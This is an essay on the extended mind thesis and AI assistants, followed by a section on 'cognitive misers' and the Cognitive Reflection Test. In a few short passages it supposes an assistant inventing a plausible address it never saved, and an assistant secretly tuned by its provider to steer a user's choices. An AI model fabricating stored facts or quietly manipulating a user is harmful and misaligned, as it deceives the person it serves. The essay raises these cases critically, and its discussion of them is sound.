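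Clark and Chalmers argue that a concept of belief that includes Otto's notebook would be more useful for explaining things. Rupert tests this against research on memory. Suppose people learn a long list of married couples, including John and Sally, and then learn that everyone has divorced and remarried, and John is now married to Mary. They learn the new couples more slowly than they would have learned a list of entirely new names because the old pairs interfere with the new ones, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook has no such difficulty.

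Another example is the generation effect. In an experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people remembered pairs of words, such as "cow" and "ball", better if they made up a sentence linking the two words than if they read one somebody else had written. Both kinds of sentence would be equally easy to look up in a notebook. Rupert argues that such differences matter because they involve what memory researchers are trying to explain.

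A defender could define memory more broadly, as any store that gives a person access to information. Rupert replies that such a broad category would explain very little, because the regularities psychologists have found in learning and forgetting don't apply to notebooks. Wheeler (2015) discusses the resulting dilemma in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*. A definition of memory detailed enough to be useful to psychologists excludes notebooks, but one broad enough to include them may not be useful to psychologists.

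The evidence about memory is less damaging to the claim that Otto has a belief. If a woman learned the second list of couples as easily as the first, we would think she had an unusual memory, but not that she had no beliefs about who was married to whom. These details seem to matter for the science of memory but not for belief, at least in the ordinary sense in which beliefs explain why people walk to one street and not another. But Clark and Chalmers also hoped that their broader concept would pick out something close to a natural kind, a category that reflects real divisions in nature, and Rupert gives good reasons to doubt that it does.

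His other main argument is that the embedded view explains the same facts more simply. If it does so without changing where we think the mind ends, he says, we should prefer it by default. Clark and Chalmers claim that their view is simpler, because it lets us explain Otto's walk without mentioning his notebook. But if rain makes the page illegible and Otto gets lost, we do have to mention it. We would also have to mention Inga's brain if a stroke affected her memory, so these cases don't show which view is simpler. The two views rarely seem to predict different behaviour, and the choice between them depends largely on how much weight we give to the ordinary idea of where a person ends. If we give it any weight, the embedded view is preferable.

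### Would the mind spread to every reference book?

Otto can also call directory assistance. The operator is always there and easy to reach, and Otto believes whatever number she gives him. Rupert argues that the first three conditions therefore imply something absurd, that Otto already has beliefs about the phone numbers of everyone in the directory.

Clark and Chalmers have a partial answer. Most people asked for a stranger's number say they don't know it, and on this view that counts against their having a belief about what it is. But a man who never said this, and always rang the operator before answering, still wouldn't know the whole directory in any ordinary sense.

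The fourth condition solves the problem, because Otto has never consciously endorsed those numbers. However, Rupert thinks the condition creates serious problems for defenders of the extended mind. People can acquire ordinary beliefs without conscious endorsement, so it seems arbitrary to require it for beliefs in notebooks. Conscious endorsement also happens inside the person, so requiring it gives the inside of the head the special status that the thesis was supposed to remove. If Otto consciously decides what goes into the notebook, it is natural to think of the notebook as a tool he uses.

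The philosopher William Lycan suggested to Rupert that a defender of the extended mind could require only that a person caused the information to be there. But someone could create an enormous database with one keystroke without knowing what it contained.

Defenders of the extended mind thesis should probably accept the fourth condition and its drawback. The thesis is only that some parts of the mind are outside the head, not that they are equal to the parts inside. Rupert says this position is consistent, although he thinks it weakens the case for preferring the thesis to the embedded view. A related problem is that people who extend their minds with reference works might suddenly know an enormous amount. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, call this an "untoward explosion of knowledge" and propose a stricter account of when an outside process becomes integrated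 into a person's mind.

It is also unclear whether the four conditions apply beyond Otto's case. Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, asks whether such criteria are universal or only reflect the properties of a paper notebook. The conditions began as a description of Otto's notebook, so we would need a further argument to show that every external belief must meet them.

Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that functionalists have no principled way to stop the mind from extending into objects outside the head. They want an account of the mind broad enough to include intelligent Martians whose insides are nothing like ours. Sprevak imagines a Martian that stores its memories as ink marks inside its head. If those marks can be memories, functionalists have no reason to exclude the ink marks in a person's diary.

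The same reasoning is also a problem for the conditions themselves. A Martian could have memories that it rarely used, or that it was born with and had never consciously endorsed. If these would still count as memories when they were inside its head, a functionalist can't exclude a book just because its owner has never read it. I might then believe everything in the unread books on my shelf. Sprevak finds this so implausible that he counts it against functionalism. A functionalist could avoid this conclusion by adding details of human psychology to the definition of belief, but Rupert's objection would then exclude Otto's notebook too. If this argument is right, a functionalist can't count the notebook as part of Otto's mind while excluding unread books, as Clark and Chalmers wanted.

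Shea and Wadham both dispute the argument. Shea, in *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, distinguishes what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a human belief. A human belief may need certain connections to consciousness and deliberate judgment, while Martians could have their own set of connected states. The notes in a human's notebook may lack the right connections to either set. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, argues that the kind of functionalism Clark relies on does not imply the extended mind. If either is right, functionalists don't have to accept that unread books contain their beliefs. But both replies also make it harder to derive Otto's belief from functionalism.

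### Tools that do what brains do badly

Some philosophers think it was a mistake to look for similarities between notebooks and memory. John Sutton distinguishes a first wave of extended-mind theories, based on the parity principle, from a second wave based on what he calls complementarity. In second-wave theories, external parts of a thinking system can work quite differently from the brain and still combine with it. Wheeler places Richard Menary's work on cognitive integration in the second wave. Menary is especially interested in how people manipulate things such as written symbols, and how this changes their abilities.

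A child learning long multiplication, for example, learns to line up the digits, multiply them one pair at a time, and carry the tens. The paper she writes on keeps the intermediate results in place, which her working memory does badly, so it would be less useful if it were more like her memory.

Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, uses such differences to defend the second wave. Memories in the brain blend and interfere with one another, whereas notes stay as we wrote them. A designer may see new forms more easily in a sketch than in a mental image. The differences that Rupert used to argue against the extended mind are therefore among the main reasons people use tools.

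But a tool can complement a person's brain without being part of her mind. Heersmink recognizes that counting everything complementary as part of the mind would include far too much. He therefore describes eight dimensions of the relationship between a person and a tool rather than offering a strict test. The higher the relationship scores on these dimensions, the more closely the person and the tool are integrated.

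| Dimension | What it concerns | Example of close integration |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How information passes between person and tool | A writer and her draft, where each change prompts the next |
| Reliability | Whether the information is there when needed | A diary that someone always carries |
| Durability | How long and how often they work together | An accountant and her calculator |
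| Trust | How readily the person accepts the information | A shopping list in her own handwriting |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to use the tool | An abacus in practised hands |
| Informational transparency | How easily she understands the information | A page in her own language |
| Individualization | How closely the tool is tailored to her | A notebook with her private abbreviations |
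| Transformation | How much using it has changed her abilities | Written numerals, for someone who has learned arithmetic |

A tool can score high on one dimension and low on another. People trust a train timetable and understand it easily, but it is the same for everyone, and information flows only one way. Otto's notebook scores high on trust and durability, but information flows in a more limited way than between a writer and a draft, because Otto writes an address down and later reads the same address back.

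The draft also shows a limit of the original four conditions. A writer rereads a paragraph to find out what is wrong with it, so she doesn't endorse it automatically. But the draft may be more involved in her thinking than any address in Otto's notebook is in his. Automatic endorsement makes sense as a condition for stored beliefs, but it suits reasoning poorly, because people often write things down to question them.

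The eight dimensions describe different kinds of reliance better than a yes-or-no test does, but they don't establish when a tool becomes part of a mind. Heersmink accepts that there is a grey area between embedded and extended systems. A supporter of the embedded view could use all eight dimensions to describe tools and still deny that any tool is ever part of a mind. The dimensions are therefore more useful for working out what someone would lose without her notebook than for deciding whether the notebook is part of her mind.

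### The cost of trusting automatically

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected in 2004 that other people can often interfere with external resources. Anyone who picks up Otto's notebook can change the museum's address in it, but nobody can alter Inga's memory that directly. People who rely on shared resources such as maps, signs and records therefore have to make an effort to watch for mistakes and deception. Parsell (2006) reports that Sterelny doubts whether external tools reduce the load on the mind, because using them is itself demanding.

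Tampering is a problem for the condition of automatic endorsement. Otto no longer meets the condition if he checks every entry for signs of tampering, but if he doesn't check, he will act on any false entry that someone inserts. Clark and Chalmers ask whether he would believe an entry that someone else had inserted, but they don't give a definite answer. Heersmink describes an Australian television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds things to it. Endorsing the list automatically makes it more like memory, but it also means that the parent buys whatever the child adds.

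The objection has two limits. Other people can distort human memory too, for example by asking a witness leading questions. Sharing a resource can also make it more trustworthy. Heersmink, citing Sterelny's later work, argues that people have good reason to trust timetables, dictionaries and maps that many others rely on. Wikipedia is a harder case, because many people share it but its contents keep changing. How much vigilance a resource requires depends on who can change it, what they would gain, and whether anyone would notice.

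Vigilance doesn't always require checking every fact. Otto could glance at the handwriting and trust any entry that was clearly his own, which would preserve most of what Clark and Chalmers meant by automatic endorsement. This check wouldn't protect him from his own mistakes, like Twin Otto's "51st Street", or help with sources he didn't write, such as a guidebook or an AI assistant.

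## Does an AI system meet the conditions for being part of a mind?

Clark and Chalmers wrote their four conditions to fit the case of a notebook. Ruth asked her assistant for her friend's address, the date of the Suez crisis and advice about her job offer, but she had stored only the address there herself. An assistant can meet the conditions for some uses and not others, so we have to test each use separately.

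The address is closest to Otto's case. Suppose Ruth keeps all her friends' addresses in the assistant, opens it on her phone whenever she needs one, and goes to whatever address it gives her. She believed each address was correct when she typed it in, and the assistant has it for that reason. If Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, then Ruth probably believed her friend lived at this address before she checked the assistant.

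Otto's page shows what he wrote on it, but the assistant may invent a plausible street if the memory feature never saved the address. An invented address would look just like a saved one, but it would not come from anything Ruth had endorsed. She would have to check what the memory feature had saved to know whether the fourth condition was met.

Now suppose that Ruth never learned the date of the Suez crisis. She can get it easily from the assistant and may accept it without checking, but she is not the reason the assistant has it. If that didn't matter, she would already believe almost everything the assistant could tell her. This is Rupert's problem of the telephone operator, with a much larger directory. Once she has read "1956" she may well believe it, but the belief is then in her head in the ordinary way. If she forgets the date and asks again next month, a saved copy of the first conversation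 would be a better candidate for part of her memory than the model would.

The conditions are hardest to apply to the job offer, because they concern stored information and Ruth's argument doesn't exist until she asks for it. A better comparison is the Tetris player, whose button-pressing Clark and Chalmers counted as part of a mental process, not as a belief. But Ruth can't tell at a glance whether an argument for turning down a job is good, the way the player can see whether a rotated shape fits the gap.

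| Condition | Friend's address | Date of the Suez crisis | Argument about the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| She consults it whenever it is relevant | Passes, if she keeps her addresses there | Passes, if she always asks it for dates | Unclear, because the decision is new |
| She can get at the information easily | Passes, if the assistant saved it | Passes | Fails, because there is nothing to find until she asks |
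| She endorses it automatically | Passes | Passes, if she doesn't check | Fails, if she thinks about it critically |
| She endorsed it in the past, and it is there for that reason | Passes | Fails | Fails |

### Should anyone trust an assistant as Otto trusts his notebook?

Margondai and colleagues see a problem with the third condition. Otto accepts what is in his notebook without checking it, but people should not accept an AI system's output that way, because it is often less reliable than it sounds. They conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

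Oddly, this means a careless user could extend her mind with an assistant when a careful one could not. The result is consistent, because the condition concerns how people treat information rather than how they should treat it, and people hold many ordinary beliefs carelessly. Ruth could also trust the assistant automatically about addresses and check everything else. But under the original conditions, advising her to check its answers is in effect advising her not to let it become part of her mind.

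Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. An extender is something outside the body that improves a person's thinking, and the benefit disappears if the extender is removed. The person need not endorse its output automatically. AI extenders adapt to their users and have abilities of their own, so they may weaken the skills they extend, make users dependent, or let others manipulate them. The idea is useful for describing these risks, but it doesn't tell us where the mind ends, because even a desk lamp that helps someone read at night could count as an extender.

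Andy Clark is more comfortable with the idea that AI systems can extend minds. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which combine the brain with resources outside the body. On this view, someone who thinks with an AI system is doing what people have always done with tools. This is a good reply to anyone who considers all such reliance unnatural, but it is weaker evidence that an assistant is part of anyone's mind. Defenders of the embedded view can accept the same history and say that people have always been good at using tools.

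Clark also advises against trusting AI automatically. In Frankel's *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (2025), he says people should treat AI "like a colleague that sometimes has great ideas" but is sometimes badly wrong, and that the more they think before using it, the better their "hybrid cognition" will be. This is sensible advice, but Otto trusts his notebook automatically, and that trust is one of the conditions Clark and Chalmers gave for counting it as part of his mind. If Clark's hybrid systems are extended minds, they must meet different conditions.

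### Whose reasoning is it?

The parity principle is less helpful for the job offer than it was for Tetris. Suppose a brain implant composed complete arguments and delivered them to Ruth. Some people would say she had reasoned her way to the conclusion, and others that she had acquired an adviser in her head. If we don't have a clear intuition about the implant, we can't use it to decide about the assistant.

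Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) take a different approach in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things*. They imagine someone at a conference who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word to criticise his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse". The speaker already held the opinion, and he makes the word his own by accepting it. An AI system tuned on his emails and papers could do the same for him. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this "midtended" cognition because it falls between intended creation, which comes from within a person, and extended processes, which bring outside material into the work.

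They think a new term is necessary because theories of the extended mind usually assume that tools are passive. A tool that only responds to its user seems better integrated the less attention it requires. Pérez-Verdugo's counterexample is a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements. The game feels smooth to her, but the racket anticipates her stroke and changes it in ways she doesn't fully notice. When a tool can act, ease of use doesn't show that the user is in control, and Heersmink's dimensions have the same weakness.

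Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo distinguish two dimensions of this kind of creation. Width is how much context the process takes into account, from a single letter to everything a person has written. Depth is how finely the contributions of person and machine alternate. The depth of midtended cognition is between that of a conversation, in which people exchange complete remarks, and that of the processes inside a brain. A good example would be Ruth writing a letter to the employer and accepting or rejecting an AI system's suggestions every few words. When she asks about the job and gets back four paragraphs, she is closer to having a conversation.

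The speaker can tell that "abstruse" is the right word because he knows what he was trying to say, but Ruth may have had no view about the job to compare the argument with. She can still make the argument her own by working through it, rejecting what doesn't apply to her and finding that the rest persuades her. But if she only agrees with the conclusion, it seems more accurate to say that she took advice.

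The philosopher Duncan Pritchard emphasizes who is in control. In an interview with Aaron James, he says that people extend their thinking by using high-level "executive" abilities to decide which lower-level tasks to hand over. These abilities include intellectual virtues, the character traits that make someone a good thinker. He argues that they can't be offloaded, because people use them to do the offloading. His paper on the subject is titled "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will", where "agentic AI" means AI that can plan and carry out tasks by itself.

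Pritchard's claim that people can't offload executive abilities seems false if taken literally. Ruth could ask the assistant which considerations matter, how much weight to give each, and when she has thought about it enough. The claim is more plausible if it means that once she hands all this over, the assistant is no longer extending her abilities. She has to coordinate the work for the result to count as her thinking. If she decides that her parents' health matters most and asks the assistant to compare travel times, the reasoning is still largely hers.

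Whether an AI system is part of its user's mind may also affect who is to blame when the reasoning is bad. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe a recruitment consultant called Janet, who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates by sex or ethnicity. If the system is only a tool, they say, attention seems to fall on its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, she seems to be responsible, because her own mind made the decisions. This contrast is probably too sharp. An employer can blame Janet for relying on a tool she didn't understand even if it isn't part of her mind, and a developer who builds a biased system is at fault even if it is.

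### Memories that nobody chose to record

Even the address is a simple case, because Ruth meant to store it. Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, consider assistants that use a person's data to work out what she believes and wants. They compiled a collection that includes five years of continuous audio recordings, and report that AI systems could reconstruct people's attitudes from such material. They propose that external memory no longer has to be recorded on purpose, and could instead be an account of the person that an AI system has built.

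This would remove the fourth condition, and the result is hard to accept. Suppose an assistant infers from Ruth's calls that she resents her parents, and she sincerely denies it. The inference may be right, but a biographer could make it too, and we wouldn't say that the biographer's notes were part of Ruth's mind. A record can describe someone's belief correctly without being part of their mind. A recording of Ruth reading out her friend's address has a better claim to being part of hers, because she endorsed the address when she said it.

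A chatbot can also rely on an external store of information, much as Otto relies on his notebook. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built "Digital Andy", which answers questions about the extended mind. They gave a language model a separate store of Clark's works rather than retraining it on them. The model looks up relevant passages before it replies, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. They ask whether the model and the store together form an extended system, as Otto and his notebook are supposed to.

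If the answer is yes, the file of saved notes in which an assistant looks up Ruth's friend's address could be part of her memory, the assistant's, or both. The assistant is using something outside the model, just as Ruth is using something outside her head. Clark has maintained that the human organism stays at the centre of extended thinking, but *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this with "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre. By that reasoning, when the assistant asks Ruth how often she sees her parents, it could be using her as part of its memory.

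The fourth condition helps with this problem too. The address is in the file because Ruth believed it, which is a reason to count it as her memory rather than the assistant's. The condition may have drawbacks, but without something like it we have no obvious way to tell whether the assistant is extending Ruth's mind or Ruth is extending the assistant's.

### Does AI bring outside interests into the self?

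Otto's notebook serves only his purposes, but an AI assistant's behaviour depends partly on what its provider wants. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes AI a new kind of extension, which can work against the person whose mind it extends.

Their argument uses the idea of System 0, which Massimo Chiriatti introduced in 2021 and developed with colleagues in 2024. System 0 is a layer of AI that filters and arranges information before System 1 or System 2 processes it. For example, when Google puts an AI-written summary above its search results, the AI has already selected pages and summarized them. The searcher has handed over that mental task, and the summary affects what she thinks next. The zero indicates that AI comes before thinking but does not itself understand anything.

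Not all AI counts as System 0. An AI system that fully qualified would adapt to the individual user, become part of how she thinks, and select what she sees before she has formed a question. Proponents of System 0 assess the second condition using Heersmink's dimensions rather than the parity principle, so the answer is a matter of degree. Even a high score doesn't establish that something is part of a mind. A rival account, which Francesco Branda calls "Thinkframes", treats AI as an environment that shapes how many people think at once. In Guido Cassinadri's version, that environment influences people's minds without being part of them.

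Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues use the term "cognitive colonization" for cases where an AI extension brings outside goals into a person's thinking. Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant designed it to keep people using it, so it tends to recommend whatever is comfortable and familiar. Over several years it becomes part of how she makes decisions. She comes to see herself as someone who dislikes change, and this affects her choices even when she isn't using the assistant. Her case would then have all the features of colonization: the assistant is integrated into her thinking, other people set its goal, the goal is hidden from her, and she would reject it on reflection if she knew about it.

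They describe colonization as a theoretical idea that researchers have not yet isolated in practice, but they cite several experiments as signs of it. In one, by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI system and kept making the same biased judgments after they stopped using it. In another, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that AI systems amplified people's biases more than other people did, and that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

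These are good reasons to worry about biased AI, but they don't show that the AI was ever part of anyone's mind. A student can repeat a teacher's mistake for years, and we don't conclude that the teacher was part of the student. If a bias remains after the AI is gone, the simplest explanation is that the person learned it and it is now in her head, as the embedded view would lead us to expect.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also cite the study by Draxler and colleagues as a sign that users experience AI's output as their own. But the participants in that study did not feel that they owned the text, which suggests the opposite. A study they cite by Jess Hohenstein and colleagues fits their view better. They report that people who used AI suggestions for emails found it increasingly hard to tell the suggested wording from what they had meant to say.

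Their account also has to explain how part of a person can threaten her. They reply that System 1 does this all the time, since people have implicit biases that they would reject on reflection. System 0 is different, they say, because System 1 is "native" to the brain and System 0 joins it from outside, like a naturalized citizen who has full citizenship. Even someone who grew up with AI would not have it as a native part of her mind.

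A defender of the extended mind should not want to give location this much importance. Suppose an advertiser persuaded Ruth as a child that only a large salary earns respect. The belief is in her brain, so it is native in their sense, but it came from someone else's commercial interests and she might reject it on reflection. The belief seems at least as foreign to her as anything in the assistant. The worry about outside interests is about where a goal came from, whether she can detect it, and whether she would endorse it. An adviser who earns a secret commission raises the same worry, though nobody thinks the adviser is part of her mind.

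### Why dependence is not enough

Being unable to manage without a phone or an AI assistant doesn't show that it is part of someone's mind, although people often conclude that it does. A person's performance drops when she loses part of an extended system, but it also drops when she loses her glasses, a night's sleep or the electricity supply.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues accept that people can depend on something that is still an ordinary tool. In their example of satellite navigation, they add that drivers treat the suggested route simply as the way to get there, and that regular users become worse at finding their own way. Neither point shows that satellite navigation is more than a tool, because most drivers follow road signs just as unthinkingly, and someone who always takes taxis may also forget the streets.

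Something could also be part of a mind without the person depending on it. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, but if she forgot, she could ask a passer-by and lose only a few minutes. Her memory counts as a belief because of how it guides her actions, not because of how much trouble she would have without it. To show that Ruth's mind includes the assistant, we would need evidence of how she uses it, not just evidence that she would be lost without it.

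### Should we test the person alone or with the assistant?

If an assistant can be part of a person's mind, testing that person's memory without it seems rather unfair. On this view, making people switch off their phones before a psychology experiment is like making them switch off part of their brains. Wheeler has argued that education should aim to train the combination of person and tool, and that this is a good reason to allow more technology in exam halls.

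Suppose that five years ago Ruth could give 40 of her 50 friends' addresses from memory. Now she can give only 10 from memory, but 49 with the assistant. On the embedded view, her memory has got worse and a tool more than makes up for it. On the extended view, her earlier memory may have included the address book she used to own. If it did, and she could have given 49 addresses with the book, her memory is about as good as it was, rather than improved from 40 to 49.

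The fall from 40 to 10 still matters under the extended view. If part of Inga's brain stopped working and another part took over, her doctors would still want to know, because she would have less in reserve. Clark himself worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. A test of unaided performance measures how well they would do without those services.

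The result of a joint test depends on which assistant Ruth uses and may change when the provider updates it. If the assistant could score 49 without her, a joint score of 49 doesn't show what she contributed. Her contribution matters most when the assistant is wrong, so a better test would let her use the assistant, include some wrong answers from it, and record whether she noticed them. This would come close to measuring what Pritchard calls executive ability.

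The April 2026 talk *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education* predicts that AI will become part of students' extended thinking and feel as natural to use as memory. But it also argues that students can't hand over intellectual character, and that writing and discussion are valuable because they develop it. In *The extended hollowed mind* (2025), Klein and Klein also treat AI as a powerful extension but argue that people still need basic knowledge of their own. They warn of a "hollowed mind", in which a person depends on AI because its answers let her routinely avoid effortful thinking. Both arguments can be right even if minds extend into tools. As with Otis's notecards, a teacher can still choose to test students without the tool.

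The test should therefore depend on what we want to know, and choosing one doesn't always require deciding first where the mind ends. An employer that will always provide the AI assistant may care mainly about how well its staff perform with it. A hospital that has to keep working when its computers fail needs to know what its doctors can do without it.

### Would removing the assistant injure its user?

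Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to the right to mental integrity, which protects people from interference with their minds without their consent. They argue that a great deal would follow if minds extended, but not that minds do extend. For example, if Otto's notebook were part of his mind, tearing out the museum's address could violate his right in the same way that altering Inga's memory by tampering with her brain would violate hers.

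Tesink and colleagues give the real example of a woman known as Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. After several years, the manufacturer ran into financial difficulties and made her have it removed. She described the device as inseparable from her new ability to act, and losing it caused her lasting emotional harm. If her mind was entirely in her brain, the removal might have violated her right because of the distress it caused. If the implant had become part of her mind, Tesink and colleagues say, the removal was itself a violation, whatever she felt afterwards.

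Tesink and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a prison that takes away an inmate's phone might be removing part of his mind. Imprisonment could then violate mental integrity as directly as a brain intervention does. Some people will take this as a reason to reform prisons, and others as a reason to doubt that phones are parts of minds.

For Ruth, it depends on what the provider changes. Deleting her friend's address without her consent would be much like tearing the page from Otto's notebook. Correcting the date of the Suez crisis would be closer to publishing a new edition of an encyclopedia, since she had never endorsed the old date. Secretly adjusting the assistant to favour jobs at companies that paid the provider would wrong her badly, but it wouldn't alter any belief she already held. The wrong would be manipulation, which we can condemn without deciding whether the assistant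 is part of her mind.

A provider that wanted to respect extended minds would also have trouble identifying them. Clowes and colleagues discuss a proposal that only the person whose mind is extended should have access to the information that extends it. To follow this rule, a company would have to know which of its customers' files were parts of their minds. It could find out only by studying how people used the files, which might violate the privacy it was trying to protect. A company that replaces an AI model has a similar problem, because it can't tell from the number of conversations whether the old model was part of someone's mind or they only used it a lot.

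We could avoid this problem by basing people's protection on the harm they would suffer. In *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023) conclude that neither of the two moral arguments they examine for the extended view shows it to be better than the embedded view. Burning a widow's only photographs of her husband seriously wrongs her, even if the photographs were never part of her mind. Similarly, a provider that plans to withdraw an assistant should warn people like Ruth and let them take their saved information, because they relied on the assistant to keep it.

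## Are people cognitive misers?

Ruth may use an assistant simply to avoid the effort of thinking, whether or not it can be part of her mind. Psychologists have long suspected that people avoid mental effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, quote Gordon Allport's 1954 remark that people overgeneralize because effort is usually "disagreeable". They credit the phrase "cognitive misers" to a 1981 work by Shelley Taylor. Her 1984 textbook with Susan Fiske made it a model of how people think about each other.

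That model came from experiments on social judgment. In one, people watched the same conversation from different seats, and each tended to think that the person they faced had influenced it most. In another, people remembered that a woman had made a comment but not which woman. People were still selective about where they put their effort. When Fiske showed participants photographs of others behaving well or badly, they looked longer at bad or extreme behaviour, which was more informative about the person.

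Fiske and Taylor now describe their original cognitive miser model as "a bit bloodless" because it left out motives. A shopper may need only a stereotype to deal with a cashier, but she will attend more closely if the cashier turns out to be a friend of a friend. Their later model, the "motivated tactician", allows for such differences in motivation.

### Unable, uninformed or unwilling

The psychologist Keith Stanovich used the idea of the miser to explain errors in reasoning generally. Visser (2009), in *Interview with Keith Stanovich*, records his distinction between the "algorithmic mind", the computing power that intelligence tests measure, and the "reflective mind", a person's disposition to use it. Stanovich also emphasizes "mindware", David Perkins's term for the knowledge and rules that people need to reason well. Someone may therefore get a problem wrong because she lacks the ability,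 because she never learned the relevant rule, or because she was unwilling to think about it, which is the only one of the three that counts as miserliness.

Stanovich's essay *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, published by Big Questions Online, gives an example of an error caused by missing knowledge. A virus infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is she to have the virus? The most common answer is 95 percent. But among 1,000 people, the test will detect the one infected person and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 999, so the chance is about 2 percent. Someone who has never learned to take account of how rare a disease is could think about this at length and still get it wrong.

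Stanovich's example of miserliness requires almost no special knowledge. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. Subtracting 400 from 600 shows that the certain outcome is the same. His explanation is that people accept a problem as it is presented and don't bother to restate it.

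### The bat and the ball

Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), published in 2005, is supposed to measure this unwillingness. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

Most people think of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. To find the right answer, call the price of the ball *x* dollars. The bat costs *x* + 1, so:

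*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10

2*x* = 0.10

*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. People who answer 10 cents may have replaced the question with an easier one, reading "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00".

In the second problem, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the task is to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the task is to work out when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, because the patch doubled in size over the last day, but the tempting answer is day 24.

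Patel (2017), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test*, sets out the case for treating these problems as a test of reflection. Frederick noticed that people who gave the right answer had often written the tempting one first and crossed it out. He thought that anyone who considered the bat-and-ball problem for a moment would see the mistake, yet students at elite universities often missed it. CRT scores also predict how well people avoid other common reasoning errors, even after researchers allow for intelligence and for how people describe their own thinking. Stanovich and his colleagues concluded that the test measures miserliness in practice.

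But the CRT also tests mathematics. Its scores correlate with measures of numeracy, or skill with numbers, at .40 to .56. And its lily pad problem is nearly identical to one that other psychologists use to test insight, the ability to see a problem in a new way.

Patel gave people the problems as multiple-choice questions without the tempting answers. If people fail only because they accept the first answer that occurs to them, removing that answer should make the problems trivially easy. Patel concluded that numeracy and insight also strongly influenced scores. A low score alone therefore can't show whether someone was unwilling to think or didn't know how to solve the problem.

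### Do people get it wrong because they think too little?

If wrong answers come from a lack of effort, people who give them should answer faster. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues tested this in *Slower is not always better* by timing 391 British undergraduates on the three problems. Students who took longer got more right, but the correlation was only .181, so time accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in scores.

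| Problem | Correct | Tempting answer | Other wrong answer | Were correct answers slower than tempting ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 117 | 259 | 15 | Yes |
| Widgets | 119 | 209 | 63 | No significant difference |
| Lily pads | 163 | 179 | 49 | No significant difference |

Only the bat-and-ball problem produced the pattern that the miser account predicts. On the lily-pad problem, the slowest students were those who gave a wrong answer other than the tempting one, presumably because they were trying to calculate something that needed no calculation. Stupple and colleagues call such people "cognitive wastrels" because they put plenty of effort into the wrong method. Even students who gave the tempting answers typically took about 19 to 25 seconds, which seems a long time to write down the first thing that came to mind.

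However, response time is an imperfect measure of effort. It includes the time spent reading the question and typing the answer, and a student who is good at algebra can reflect quickly. Evans and Stanovich do not count slowness as a defining feature of reflective thinking. Scores on the three problems were also only weakly related to one another (the test's reliability was .47), which limits how strongly the test can correlate with anything else. But correcting for this would raise the correlation only to about .26. Stupple and colleagues conclude that miserliness partly explains wrong answers but is not the main explanation, which seems right.

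People who give the tempting answer may also suspect that something is wrong. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity: cognitive misers are no happy fools* (2013), De Neys, Rossi and Houdé compared the bat-and-ball problem with a version that did not tempt people to substitute an easier question. People who got the original wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the other version.

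This finding partly supports the miser account, because a person who doubts her answer and submits it anyway seems more miserly than one who never noticed a problem. But she may have looked for a better answer and not found one, which would explain the 20 seconds. Her lower confidence also doesn't show that she knew what her mistake was. She may have only vaguely sensed that the question was harder than it looked.

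Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The smart System 1*, present evidence that people can solve the bat-and-ball problem intuitively, without first having to correct a wrong intuition. If so, a high score on such problems may reflect well-practised arithmetic more than a habit of checking.

### Choosing the easier task

Kool and colleagues gave people a choice between an easy task and a hard one, which the CRT doesn't do. They believed this was the first direct test of whether people avoid mental effort.

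In their first experiment, 43 people drew 500 cards from two decks on a screen. Each card showed a blue or purple number. They had to say whether a blue number was less than five, or whether a purple number was even. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from card to card, and in the other it usually changed, so people had to keep switching between the two questions. Nobody told them about this difference. On average they chose the easier deck 68 percent of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more than half the time.

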